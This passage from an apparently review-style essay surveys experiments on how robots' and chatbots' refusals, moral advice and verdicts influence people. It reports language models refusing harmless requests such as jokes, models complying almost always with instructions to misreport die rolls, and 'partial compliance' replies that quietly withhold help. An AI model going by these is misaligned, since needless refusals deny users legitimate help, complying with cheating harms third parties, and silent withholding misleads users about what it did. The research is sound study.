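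Students also had to guess what the researchers wanted. In the follow-up, those who spared the tower were less inclined to say the robot had been "supposed to" knock it down (3.9 on a nine-point scale, versus 7.7 for the others). A protest might have suggested to them that the red tower was off limits, or that the experiment was really about whether they would stop. But they answered the "supposed to" question afterward, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

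Briggs and Scheutz proposed an experiment that would help separate these explanations. In it, the robot says calmly that it is unethical to destroy another agent's property. If that worked as well as sobbing, pity could not fully explain the effect. A robot that stopped to report a low battery would show how much of the effect comes from the interruption alone.

They also doubted that many students would have spared the tower if offered a sizable sum to knock down all three. Nobody lost anything by giving in to the robot, so the experiments show that a protest can change behavior when people lose almost nothing by heeding it.

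### Moral advice before a temptation

In the usual cheating experiment, participants roll a die, report the number and receive more money for some numbers than for others, so they can earn more by lying. A robot that urges honesty beforehand is giving advice, not refusing, because nobody has asked it for help, but its advice can contain the same moral claim as a refusal.

Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a robot's advice could deter cheating in three studies with 1,693 participants in total. The robot either gave no advice or encouraged honesty by appealing to moral rules, to the participant's character or to the participant's role in a community. None of these appeals deterred cheating, and neither did introducing the robot as a machine with moral capacity.

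Participants who attributed more moral capacity to the robot were more likely to cheat. Kim and colleagues attribute this to reactance, which is resistance to a message that feels like a threat to one's freedom. On this reading, people are irritated by a reminder from something that seems to judge them, though they could easily ignore the same reminder from a gadget. This is only a correlation, and some other trait of these participants could explain both their view of the robot and their cheating.

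An earlier study by members of the same team, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021), compared a robot with a human to test whether advice to be honest fails no matter who gives it. The 663 online participants watched videos of either a Nao robot or a human research assistant, who gave one of the three kinds of advice or none. The die was virtual, so the researchers could see who lied. When the human said that a good member of the online worker community would not cheat at the others' expense, the odds of cheating were about 62% lower than with no advice. None of the robot's advice had a clear effect.

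The study is weak evidence that people take moral advice from humans but not from robots. The effect of the human's advice was barely statistically significant (p = .0465), and it was one of six comparisons between advice and no advice. Even if no advice worked, six independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The report of the study also gives no direct test of whether the human's advice worked better than the robot's.

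Other evidence suggests that people hold back less in front of machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a study by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times more when interacting with a machine than with a human. If people are honest partly because they care what others think of them, a robot's disapproval may matter less to them.

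### Advice to work carefully and to give

Wen, Kim and colleagues, in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies* (2022), tried to strengthen a norm that their participants already accepted, that paid online workers should work carefully. Across four experiments, 316 people counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in two passages. Between the passages, a Nao robot in a video reminded some of them that they were obligated to provide good data in return for payment, and told others that "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data." A control group in each experiment heard only thanks and an instruction to continue.

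The researchers compared the groups on accuracy and time in all four experiments, and on attitudes, intentions and perceived norms in two of them. Only two of these 16 comparisons favored an effect of the robot's reminder, both for the reminder about being a good participant. In the second experiment, which had only 16 people in each group, that reminder improved attitudes toward careful work compared with the control group (Bayes factor of about 4). In the fourth, it improved accuracy (Bayes factor of about 18).

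In that fourth experiment, participants filled in a survey between the reminder and the second passage. It asked about doing their job well, and Wen and colleagues suggest that it made them reflect on the reminder. The first experiment also had a survey at that point but showed no clear improvement in accuracy, possibly because those participants had already answered the same survey at the start. The researchers concede that some of their positive results could be due to chance because they made so many comparisons.

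To measure perceived norms, participants rated statements such as that most people who are important to them approve of doing a paid job as well as possible. In the two experiments that measured changes in these ratings, the data favored "no effect" by about 4 to 1 and 3 to 1. These results are informative partly because few studies have measured whether a machine's moral talk changes a perceived norm and also included a group that heard none. But workers received only one brief reminder of something they already believed, so there was little room for change.

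Charitable giving leaves more room for persuasion because it is voluntary. In a 2023 study, *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, Kim, Wen and colleagues had 61 students type up invoices for about 15 minutes, then gave each of them nine tickets for a lottery with $50 prizes. A Pepper robot in the room encouraged them to donate tickets to a fund for fellow students in need, then appeared to shut itself down so that they could decide in private. The median donation was four tickets among students who heard that helping people in need is morally right, and seven among those who heard that they had responsibilities as members of the university community.

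Unlike the other advice studies, this one had no group without advice, so we can't tell whether either appeal raised or lowered donations. If students would have donated five tickets without advice, the appeal to community raised donations and the appeal to moral principle lowered them. If they would have donated three, both appeals raised donations. The evidence that the two appeals had different effects is also weak, since the difference was significant only in a one-sided test (p = .048).

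Another result suggests that the appeal to principle may have backfired with some students. Among those who heard it, students who felt closer to others at the university donated less (a correlation of −0.61), but the appeal to community showed no such relationship. The researchers had predicted that closeness would increase donations. Students reported how close they felt only after deciding what to donate. The researchers suggest that the moral principle put some students off donating, and that these students then made up for giving little by claiming to feel close to the others.

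### Does permission move people more than objection?

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested advice to lie as well as advice not to. They first paid people to write short texts encouraging either honesty or dishonesty in a die-rolling game, then used these texts to train GPT-J, an open language model that is tiny by current standards, to write similar advice. In the main experiment, 1,817 new participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of 1 was worth £0.50 and a report of 6 £3, and the researchers paid one participant in ten.

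If everyone had been honest, the average report would have been about 3.5. Participants who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some of them lied. The table shows the average reports of participants who read advice without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

| Advice | Written by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Lie | 4.59 | 4.58 |

AI advice to lie raised reports by 0.61, or about 0.4 standard deviations. AI advice to be honest had no detectable effect, and advice from people followed the same pattern. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice did not weaken its influence. Those who knew that the advice to lie came from an AI reported 4.61 on average.

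Permission therefore seems to have influenced people more than objection did, much as clarifying questions made an immoral command seem more acceptable. But advice to be honest had a smaller possible effect. Lying had raised the average by only 0.48 in the group without advice, so perfect advice to be honest could have lowered it by no more than that, while advice to lie could have raised it by more than 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the AI's advice to be honest runs from a drop of about 0.28 to a rise of 0.31, so the advice might have prevented more than half of the lying without a detectable effect.

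Money also affects the comparison, because advice to lie gives people a reason to do what pays, while following advice to be honest means earning less. Leib and colleagues suggest that advice to lie works as an excuse, but participants did not shift much of the responsibility to the adviser. On a scale from 0 (the participant was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), their average answer was about 28 for an AI adviser and 27 for a human one.

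Leib and colleagues also measured perceived norms. Among participants who knew the source of their advice, those encouraged to lie considered overreporting more appropriate (34 versus 26 on a 100-point scale) and more common (76 versus 67) than those encouraged to be honest. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no clear difference. The researchers did not compare either group with participants who got no advice, so advice to lie may have weakened the norm, advice to be honest may have strengthened it, or both. Participants answered these questions after reporting their roll, so some who had lied may have justified it afterward by deciding that lying was common.

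People who meet a refusal are in a different state of mind from the participants, who had not asked for advice and many of whom never intended to lie. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a fraud already plans to commit it, so the chatbot's objection has to overcome that intention. But a refusal also creates a practical obstacle, which advice alone does not.

### Blocking and persuading

A refusal can reduce wrongdoing by withholding help. If a thief needs a driver and the driver says no, the robbery may not happen, whatever the thief thinks of the driver's reasons. A refusal can also change the thief's mind, and only this second effect could alter the thief's moral views. Both effects would show up in crime statistics as fewer robberies.

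*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about withholding help. The researchers asked 390 people to write two sets of instructions for reporting ten die rolls on their behalf, one for a human agent and one for a machine. People earned more money when the agent reported higher rolls. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, and language models such as GPT-4 acted as the machines.

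When people in the die-rolling task told the agent to report a six every time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. In a second task, people could tell the agent to underreport their earnings to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests for full cheating in that task. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across both tasks, even though in the die-rolling task they earned a bonus for doing what the other person wanted.

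Refusals can block cheating without changing anyone's moral views. In the experiment, 55 people asked the machine to report all sixes. At 98% compliance, 54 of them would get the false reports they wanted, compared with only 14 to 22 at the human agents' rate. The refusals could hardly have changed these people's views, because the agents carried out the instructions in a separate part of the study, and those who had asked for cheating had no chance to hear a refusal and reconsider.

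Köbis and colleagues got the models to refuse more often by adding a warning to the instructions. Across all the models, the most effective warning was a prohibition at the end of the user's message: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had much less effect on most of them. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current ones.

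Blocking works only if people don't get the same thing done another way. In two of the researchers' other experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, about 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When people instead set a dial for a machine anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let them profit from false reports without spelling out a lie. If a machine refused to cheat for them, many of these people might not be willing to lie themselves.

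That is an inference from different groups of people, and the 95% may be too high because participants saw their rolls on a screen, where the researchers could check them. This tends to make people more honest. Finding a more compliant machine is also an easier way around a refusal than doing the job by hand. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest ones.

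An experiment could separate blocking from persuasion by comparing a moral refusal with an error message. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for a fake restaurant review and get an error message, and 65 of them then write the review themselves. Another 100 make the same request, and the chatbot refuses, saying that a fake review would deceive diners. If only 50 of them write it themselves, withholding help prevented 35 reviews in each group, and the moral objection prevented 15 more in the second. Researchers would have to ask people about their beliefs to learn whether those 15 had changed their minds or just remembered what they already thought.

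The protesting robot obeyed the fourth order, so a determined student could always get the tower knocked down, and most of those who spared it must have chosen to. But the protest made one student in the follow-up think there was no choice. The student explained, "I doubted that it would ever knock down the red tower."

### Can a machine be the first to disobey?

The best-known evidence that one refusal can lead to another comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s. An experimenter ordered participants to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was an accomplice. In one version, 26 of 40 participants gave the strongest shock. In another, each participant worked alongside two more accomplices who posed as fellow volunteers and refused to go on, one after the other. The experimenter then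 told the participant to continue alone, and only 4 of 40 gave the strongest shock.

Milgram suggested several reasons for the difference. The peers showed participants that refusing was possible and that nothing terrible happened to those who did. They also confirmed many participants' suspicion that it was wrong to shock the man.

Many of Milgram's participants had been uneasy about the shocks from the start. Their peers' refusal made it easier for them to do what they were already inclined to do, much as the advice to lie did for people who wanted the money. This suggests that a machine's refusal would most influence someone who is under pressure to do wrong and would rather not. The participants with robot advisers were in the opposite situation, because they stood to gain by cheating and nobody was pressuring them.

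A chatbot's user usually gives the orders, and so is closer to Milgram's experimenter than to his participants. But sometimes the user is passing on someone else's order. Suppose an accountant's manager wants some invoices backdated. The accountant asks a chatbot to change the dates, and it replies that this would be fraud. The accountant and the chatbot have both received the improper order, and the chatbot is the first to refuse.

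The chatbot's refusal can confirm the accountant's suspicion and provide an excuse to take back to the manager ("the software won't do it"). It is less convincing as evidence that refusing is safe, because the chatbot has no job to lose, whereas the peers in Milgram's experiment seemed to be ordinary volunteers facing the same experimenter. The accountant might also attribute the refusal to a rule that a company wrote to protect itself, and so not see it as an example to follow.

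People will take orders from a robot, at least in a laboratory. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* describes a milder version of Milgram's experiment, in which a robot gave orders to 20 participants and a professor gave orders to another 20. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten buttons. With groups this small, the robot might still have had noticeably less authority than the professor. Participants may also have been obeying the university that put the robot in charge.

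An authority and a rebellious peer influence people differently, and there seems to be no published experiment in which a machine is the peer. In such an experiment, some participants could work with a robot that stops partway through and refuses to continue because the task is wrong, while others work with a robot that stops at the same moment because of a fault. If more participants quit after the refusal than after the fault, the robot's objection would have had an effect beyond that of the interruption. A third group, with a human partner who refuses in the same words, would show how much it matters that the partner is a machine.

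## How the wording of a refusal affects the people who hear it

When a machine refuses a request on moral grounds, the person who made it may take the objection as evidence that the act could be wrong. Or they may think less of the machine and decide it is prissy, has misunderstood, or has no business judging them. Both can happen at once, since people sometimes resent a reminder and still act on it. But resentment gives them a motive to find fault with the objection, and how much they resent it depends partly on the wording. Research on wording mostly measures how people feel about the reply and rarely measures what they learn about the act.

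### Why a moral refusal stings

Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) explain in *What a Thing to Say!* that face threat can take two forms, because people want to be respected and to be free of impositions. Any refusal, even "I can't write reviews", threatens the hearer's sense of freedom because it limits what they can do. A moral refusal, such as "that would be wrong", also threatens their self-respect because it suggests that a decent person wouldn't have asked.

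Threats to freedom can provoke reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm first described in 1966. People may do the forbidden thing anyway, want it more, or turn against whoever forbade it. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of reactance to different styles of chatbot feedback, quotes participants who turned against the chatbot. One found it strange that a chatbot questioned their decision not to vote. Another minded the tone more than the content: "Offering better choices is one thing, offering them with that attitude was new." A third thought the chatbot sounded like a comedy routine and didn't take it seriously.

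People also resent a moral refusal when it reflects badly on something they have done themselves. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) asked participants to judge someone who had refused to do a racist task. Participants who had done the task themselves disliked the refuser, but uninvolved observers did not. A further experiment traced the dislike to participants' belief that the refuser would look down on them. In another, the dislike disappeared when participants had first described a trait or value important to them.

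Chatbot users are even more exposed to judgment than these participants, because the chatbot objects to their own requests. However, many people may not care whether a chatbot looks down on them, which would give them less reason to resent its objection but also less reason to take it seriously.

### Five ways to answer the same request

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on wording. The researchers asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot replies each. The requests all sounded innocent, and the researchers told participants what motive to imagine. A participant might imagine asking for some classic jokes, either as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or as someone looking for jokes that could offend particular groups. Another might imagine asking how vaccines work, either as a medical student or as the author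 of a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are harmful.

Each participant imagined four harmless motives and four malicious ones. Some participants got full answers when their motive was harmless and refusals when it was malicious. For the others it was the other way round. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written five kinds of reply to each request in advance:

- A flat refusal declined without giving a reason.
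- An explained refusal declined and gave a reason, such as that the information could enable harm.
- A redirection declined but offered related information.
- Partial compliance gave a vague, general answer that left out anything the user could act on, without mentioning that it did so.
- Full compliance answered the request.

The table shows how far the average rating of each reply was from that of a full answer, in points on a seven-point scale.

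| Reply | Ethical appropriateness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −0.62 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Explained refusal | −1.45 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −1.71 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Flat refusal | −2.36 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

On all four measures, participants reacted less than half as negatively to partial compliance as to a flat refusal. One likely reason is that partial compliance didn't look much like a refusal. When asked how far the chatbot had complied, participants rated partial compliance only 1.3 points below a full answer, and a flat refusal 4.2 points below. Users who don't notice that a chatbot is withholding something can't learn from its reasons for withholding it.

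Compared with flat refusals, refusals that gave a reason scored about 0.9 points higher on ethical appropriateness and 1.5 points higher on transparency, but only half a point lower on frustration. People who heard a reason were more willing to accept that the chatbot had behaved properly, though they were still annoyed at not getting what they asked for. An objection that people find reasonable could plausibly influence them even if it annoys them.

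### Rating the reply is not rating the act

Zheng and colleagues conclude that users' ethical judgments are "not fixed, but shaped by model behavior." The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the user's motive explained less than 0.1%. This doesn't show that refusals change people's moral views, because participants were asked how ethically appropriate *the chatbot's response* was. Their ratings differed because they were rating different replies.

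To find out whether a refusal changes moral judgments of the requested act, researchers would have to ask people, for example, how acceptable it is to collect jokes to offend others. Zheng and colleagues asked how far the chatbot should have complied, but they used the answers to explain other ratings, not as an outcome. Even if a refusal had changed those answers, it would have changed a standard for chatbots, not necessarily one for people.

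The finding that motive hardly mattered is also weaker than it looks, because it is an average across all the replies, and effects in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Adding up the coefficients in the study's most detailed regression shows that participants rated a flat refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when their assigned motive was malicious than when it was harmless, and an explained refusal about 0.6 points more appropriate. They rated a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate when the motive was malicious.

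Zheng and colleagues read the same regression differently, as showing that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless ones. But the regression also includes a term for whether the chatbot treated the user as their motive deserved, which in this design is determined by the motive and the type of reply together. The regression therefore can't separate the effects of the three, and only their sums are meaningful. The sums suggest that people are more willing to accept a refusal when they can see its purpose.

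Participants only imagined wanting to offend someone or spread lies about vaccines. They had no real plan to defend and little self-respect at stake, so the study probably understates how much a moral refusal hurts. The researchers also couldn't check whether participants stayed in their roles. Each exchange ended after one prewritten reply, so participants couldn't argue, explain themselves or ask again.

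### Do users mind the objection or the missing answer?

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied people who made their own requests. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, gets replies from two language models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, using a classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, such as those due to a lack of live data. On a test set, the classifier matched hand-assigned labels 88% of the time.

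Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers. Pasch suggests that users find ethical refusals patronizing because they seem like judgments of the user's intentions, whereas technical refusals only describe a limitation.

But the two kinds of refusal are also compared with different alternatives. If a user asks for the current price of gold, a model without live data can refuse or make up a number, and the user may reasonably prefer the refusal. If the user asks for a rude joke, though, the rival model can tell one. The user may then prefer the joke to an ethical refusal only because they wanted a joke, not because the refusal was moralizing.

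A better test of whether users dislike moral talk is how they react when a model voices an ethical concern and then does the task. One model, for example, said that it did not encourage gambling and then provided betting formulas. Pasch estimated how each kind of reply affected the chance of winning, adjusting for model and reply length. Compared with an ordinary answer, a full ethical refusal lowered it by about 37 percentage points, an ethical remark followed by help by only about 7, and a technical caveat followed by help by about 10. Users therefore seem to mind the missing answer much more than the moral objection. These results don't show that the objection influenced users, since someone who wants betting formulas can easily skip it.

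Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a 9-point higher chance of winning, while length made no clear difference for technical refusals. Refusals that stayed closer to the topic of the request also did slightly better. Longer refusals may have won because they gave reasons or because they offered alternatives that users found helpful, but the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

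How often ethical refusals won also depended on the request. An automated OpenAI moderation tool found nothing objectionable in 70% of the requests that drew an ethical refusal, which included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7% of comparisons on these requests and 11% on those the tool flagged. On requests about illegal activity, they won 15%. Someone who hears a moral objection to a harmless joke has good reason to conclude that the chatbot has poor moral judgment, and may then discount its objection to something worse. Pasch could not test this because the comparisons did not follow users over time.

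Chatbot Arena's users chose to compare models, and may be less patient with refusals than most people. Their votes record which reply they preferred, but not why. Someone could vote against a refusal and still come away thinking the request had been a bad idea.

### An apology, a diversion or a reason

An earlier paper, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), compared four styles of refusal: a brief one without a reason, a factual one, an opinionated one and one that diverted the user to something else. One study covered refusals due to technical limits and another covered refusals due to policy. Participants found the brief style the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked the diverting style.

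Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their five types of reply from this work, and they also found that people reacted worst to a refusal without a reason. But in their study redirection did no better than an explanation, and participants considered it less transparent. People presumably like redirection more when it offers something they can use. Someone who wants a fake restaurant review, for example, may or may not have a use for help with a real one.

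Many chatbot refusals begin with an apology, which in human conversation softens the threat to the listener's public self-image. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analyzed the language of such refusals and found that they tend to raise the stakes despite the apology. "I'm sorry" seems to blame the chatbot, but if the next sentence calls the request harmful, the blame shifts to the user. The user may then hear the apology as formulaic or even condescending.

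### Guilt without a refusal

People rarely feel guilty about breaking a rule they reject, so guilt suggests that they have accepted a moral message. *When Machines Stir Our Conscience* (Mücksch, Brendel and Siems, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can make people feel guilty. In the first experiment, 239 people imagined that they were very hungry and ordered burgers through an app meant to help them eat healthily. A humanlike chatbot assisted them without refusing any orders, and it told some of them about the negative health consequences of their choices.

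The information raised participants' average score for shame, guilt, embarrassment, regret and disgust from 1.19 to 2.42. The share who changed their order rose from 22% to 52%, while satisfaction with the chatbot stayed almost the same (4.65 without the information and 4.67 with it). These figures leave out participants who also saw pictures of handwashing, a test of whether the idea of cleansing relieves guilt.

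In a second experiment, 243 people used an ordinary point-and-click menu. The same kind of information made no clear difference to their emotions (1.84 without it and 1.72 with it) or to the share who changed their order (36% and 42%). The humanlike chatbot seems to have made the message harder to ignore. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, and the groups differed even without the information. The gap is smaller when comparing only people who received the information (2.42 with the chatbot and 1.72 with the menu).

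Participants probably agreed before the experiment that they should eat healthily, so the chatbot seems to have reminded them of a norm without teaching them a new one. But the results show that a chatbot can make people uncomfortable about a choice, and perhaps get them to change it, without making them like the chatbot less. It may have helped that participants could still order whatever they wanted.

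### What onlookers want a robot to say

Users of Chatbot Arena preferred technical refusals to ethical ones, but people who watch a robot refuse somebody else seem to prefer ethical ones. Hanson and colleagues showed participants videos in which a man or woman tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants watched the robot refuse in four ways and picked the reply they liked best. The robot gave a moral reason, stated its chance of failing (10% for pushing the cup, 50% for dropping it and 100% for throwing it), gave both reasons, or said only "I cannot do that."

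Each participant chose three times, and they picked a reply with a moral reason in 258 of the 291 choices. In about half of those, the reply also mentioned the robot's physical limits. They picked a reply that gave only the physical limits 13 times and the bare refusal 20 times. Participants preferred moral reasons about as strongly when the cup was empty as when it held hot coffee. One explained that the robot's throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor." Others wanted the robot to mention its limits as well, so that the person would stop asking.

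The robot in this study was correcting someone else, so participants had nothing to lose from its moral objection. Monin and colleagues' observers likewise didn't object to people who refused on moral grounds. But two other differences could explain the contrast with Chatbot Arena. Pouring coffee on a sleeping woman is worse than most requests that chatbots refuse. And every reply in the videos was a refusal, so participants never had to choose between hearing a moral reason and getting what they wanted.

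Mott and colleagues put 31 people from a university closer to the position of the person refused. Each played Riley, who is building a circuit with a teammate, Sam, and a robot that is a talking head. While Sam was out of the room, the participant read out Riley's requests for the robot to share Sam's payment code, falsify the team's time, agree that Sam was unqualified, or help with a harmless prank. The robot answered in one of four styles. *We Don't Ask Such Things*, by Mott, Smith and colleagues, repeated the experiment with 200 people who watched videos online.

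The table shows the average rating for each style on a scale from 1 to 7. The first number is from the in-person experiment and the second is from the online one.

| Style | What the robot says | Appropriate | Likely to be effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.11 / 5.76 | 5.32 / 5.17 |
| Formal | It apologizes and says that "on this team, we don't ask such things." | 5.85 / 6.14 | 5.00 / 5.13 |
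| Familiar | It calls Riley "friend" and jokes about getting the team into trouble. | 4.62 / 5.24 | 4.12 / 4.63 |
| Vague | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 4.62 / 5.14 | 3.65 / 4.05 |

In both experiments, participants thought the two direct styles, formal and blunt, were more likely to be effective than the familiar and vague ones. They expected the formal and blunt replies to work about equally well, but considered the formal one the most appropriate. People can spare each other's feelings with a vague or joking reply, but this doesn't seem to work for robots. One participant in the online study complained that the teammate couldn't tell whether the vague reply meant yes or no.

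Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", which means a robot should always be direct, but blunter about serious wrongs and gentler about minor ones. In the first experiment, participants considered the blunt reply about as appropriate as the formal one when Riley asked for Sam's payment code, but much less appropriate when Riley insulted Sam (4.45 versus 5.68). The larger online study found no clear sign that the best style depended on the request, so it supports a direct and formal style more than it supports matching the robot's harshness to the offense. A better reason to adjust the tone is the earlier finding, from *Tact in Noncompliance*, that people like a robot less when it rebukes someone for a trivial request.

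The experiments tested only one or two sentences in each style, so the ratings may depend as much on what the robot said as on how politely it said it. Only in the formal reply did the robot describe what the team does and doesn't do. In the terms of social norm research, it was telling Riley what other people expect. This might have made the reply more convincing than a bare verdict that the request was wrong, but neither experiment measured what participants believed about the team's norms or the requests after hearing the reply. The ratings of effectiveness are also only predictions, and participants may have been too optimistic, since robots' moral advice had little clear effect in most experiments that measured behavior.

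When participants in the online study were asked what else they would want to know, some asked whether the robot had any authority over the team, as a supervisor would. Others asked whether it would report what Riley had said. People may care about a robot's right to object as well as its choice of words. A robot that reports people could also make them behave better out of fear of punishment, without changing their minds.

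Hanson and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that robots may reinforce sexist stereotypes if they refuse as politely as people expect. Winkle and colleagues instead studied robots that talk back to sexist abuse. In their 2021 study, *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, they reported that such a robot could gain credibility with girls and reduce gender bias among boys, although the effects depended in complicated ways on the gender of everyone involved. A 2022 follow-up compared reactions across cultures. The robot was objecting to an insult rather than refusing a request, so these results concern moral objections in general. But the 2021 study is a rare attempt to measure what matters for norms, because gender bias is an attitude toward people rather than an opinion of the robot's reply.

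### Which wordings could convey a norm?

A refusal can teach someone that an act is wrong only if they notice the refusal, understand that the reason is moral, and don't dismiss the machine that gave it. Few wordings are likely to achieve all three. Suppose again that someone asks a chatbot for a fake restaurant review.

When a user asks a chatbot to write a fake review, "I can't do that" is probably the worst answer, because it frustrates people the most and gives them no moral reason. If the chatbot instead offers general remarks about what makes a good review, the user will be less annoyed but may not realize that it has refused. "You should be ashamed of asking" makes the moral point unmistakable, but it also gives the user the strongest motive to turn against the chatbot. Onlookers might approve of such a rebuke if the request were serious enough, but a request for a fake review probably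 isn't.

The most promising answer would be something like "I won't write this, because diners would trust a review from someone who has never eaten there. I'd be glad to help you review a place you know." It refuses clearly, explains who would be harmed, and criticizes the act without commenting on the user's character. The experiments suggest that users would find it more appropriate than a flat refusal, though still frustrating. A reason specific to restaurant reviews may also work better than a general one about harmful content. However, *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a paper on how AI could help writers by refusing them, notes that little research has tested refusals tailored to a particular field.

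The chatbot could also call the fake review dishonest and then write it. The results from Chatbot Arena suggest that users would hardly mind, but helping might make the chatbot's objection less convincing. It would seem to consider the dishonesty tolerable, just as a robot that asks which computer to destroy seems willing to destroy one.

Developers have reason to prefer wordings that users like, and some tell their models not to moralize. If they trained models purely on users' choices, the models would probably learn to give vague, partial answers more often. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested rarely gave such answers. The automated scoring models that developers use in training often ranked these answers last, even though users liked them best among the alternatives to a full answer. If developers adjust these scores to match users' preferences, chatbots could withhold as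 much as before while giving fewer moral objections.

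## How chatbots' moral verdicts change users' judgments

Some experiments ask people what they think of an act after a chatbot has called it right or wrong. This comes much closer to measuring a change in moral views than studies of wording do, since those mostly ask what people think of the chatbot's reply. But the chatbots in these experiments gave verdicts, arguments or advice and never refused a request, so the results are indirect evidence about refusals. They show how readily people take moral judgments from a machine, but a refusal with the same message might have more or less influence.

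### Contradictory advice about a runaway trolley

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used an inconsistency in the first version of ChatGPT for their study, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. When they asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others, it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

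They then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 people in the United States, along with a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

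The advice affected judgments in both versions. In the bridge version, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT had argued for it, compared with 25% when ChatGPT had argued against it. Among other participants, who saw the same answers attributed to a "moral advisor" with no mention of ChatGPT, the figures were 72% and 17%.

80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the researchers had assigned the advice at random, so it should have had no relation to the judgments participants would have made on their own. The judgments they thought they would have made still leaned toward the advice they had read. Participants also thought that others were easier to influence than they were.

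The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers analyzed only the 767 people who could say afterward who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this filter in advance, but it can make advice seem to influence people when it didn't. Suppose some people skim the advice, make up their own minds, and later assume that the advice agreed with them. Those whose advice did agree pass the check, and the others fail it. The skimmers who remain in the analysis all seem to have followed the advice, although none of them did. Experiments without such a filter have also found effects, so the filter probably doesn't explain all of the effect here.

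### Do people need a reason?

The arguments in ChatGPT's answers might have convinced people. To test this, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge experiment but cut the arguments from half of the answers, leaving only the recommendation. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting data. The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants who passed the same kind of check approved of pushing the stranger.

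| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Participants found advice more plausible when it included an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it, whether it came from ChatGPT or the moral advisor. The difference between the two sources was not significant either, although in both studies the gap between the two kinds of advice was somewhat wider for the moral advisor. People may therefore discount a chatbot's advice a little.

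*Justification optional*, the published version of the follow-up, suggests that people welcome advice because it offers "an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma." Another possibility is that the trolley problem hardly needs an argument. Anyone can see that five deaths are worse than one and that pushing a man off a bridge is horrible, so a recommendation without reasons may be enough to make people focus on one of these thoughts. Participants may also have taken the advice as a hint about the answer the researchers expected.

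*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday moral dilemmas instead of trolley problems. Participants considered human advisers more trustworthy than language models but found both equally persuasive. When participants talked with a real model, its past performance didn't affect how persuasive it was. In the last of the three studies, the model defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were again no more persuasive than none, but absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive.

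Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice separately and accept it if it seems good enough. If so, giving a poor reason could be less persuasive than giving none. For example, a chatbot that refuses to tell a harmless joke, saying it might endanger someone, could be less persuasive than one that just says the joke is wrong.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

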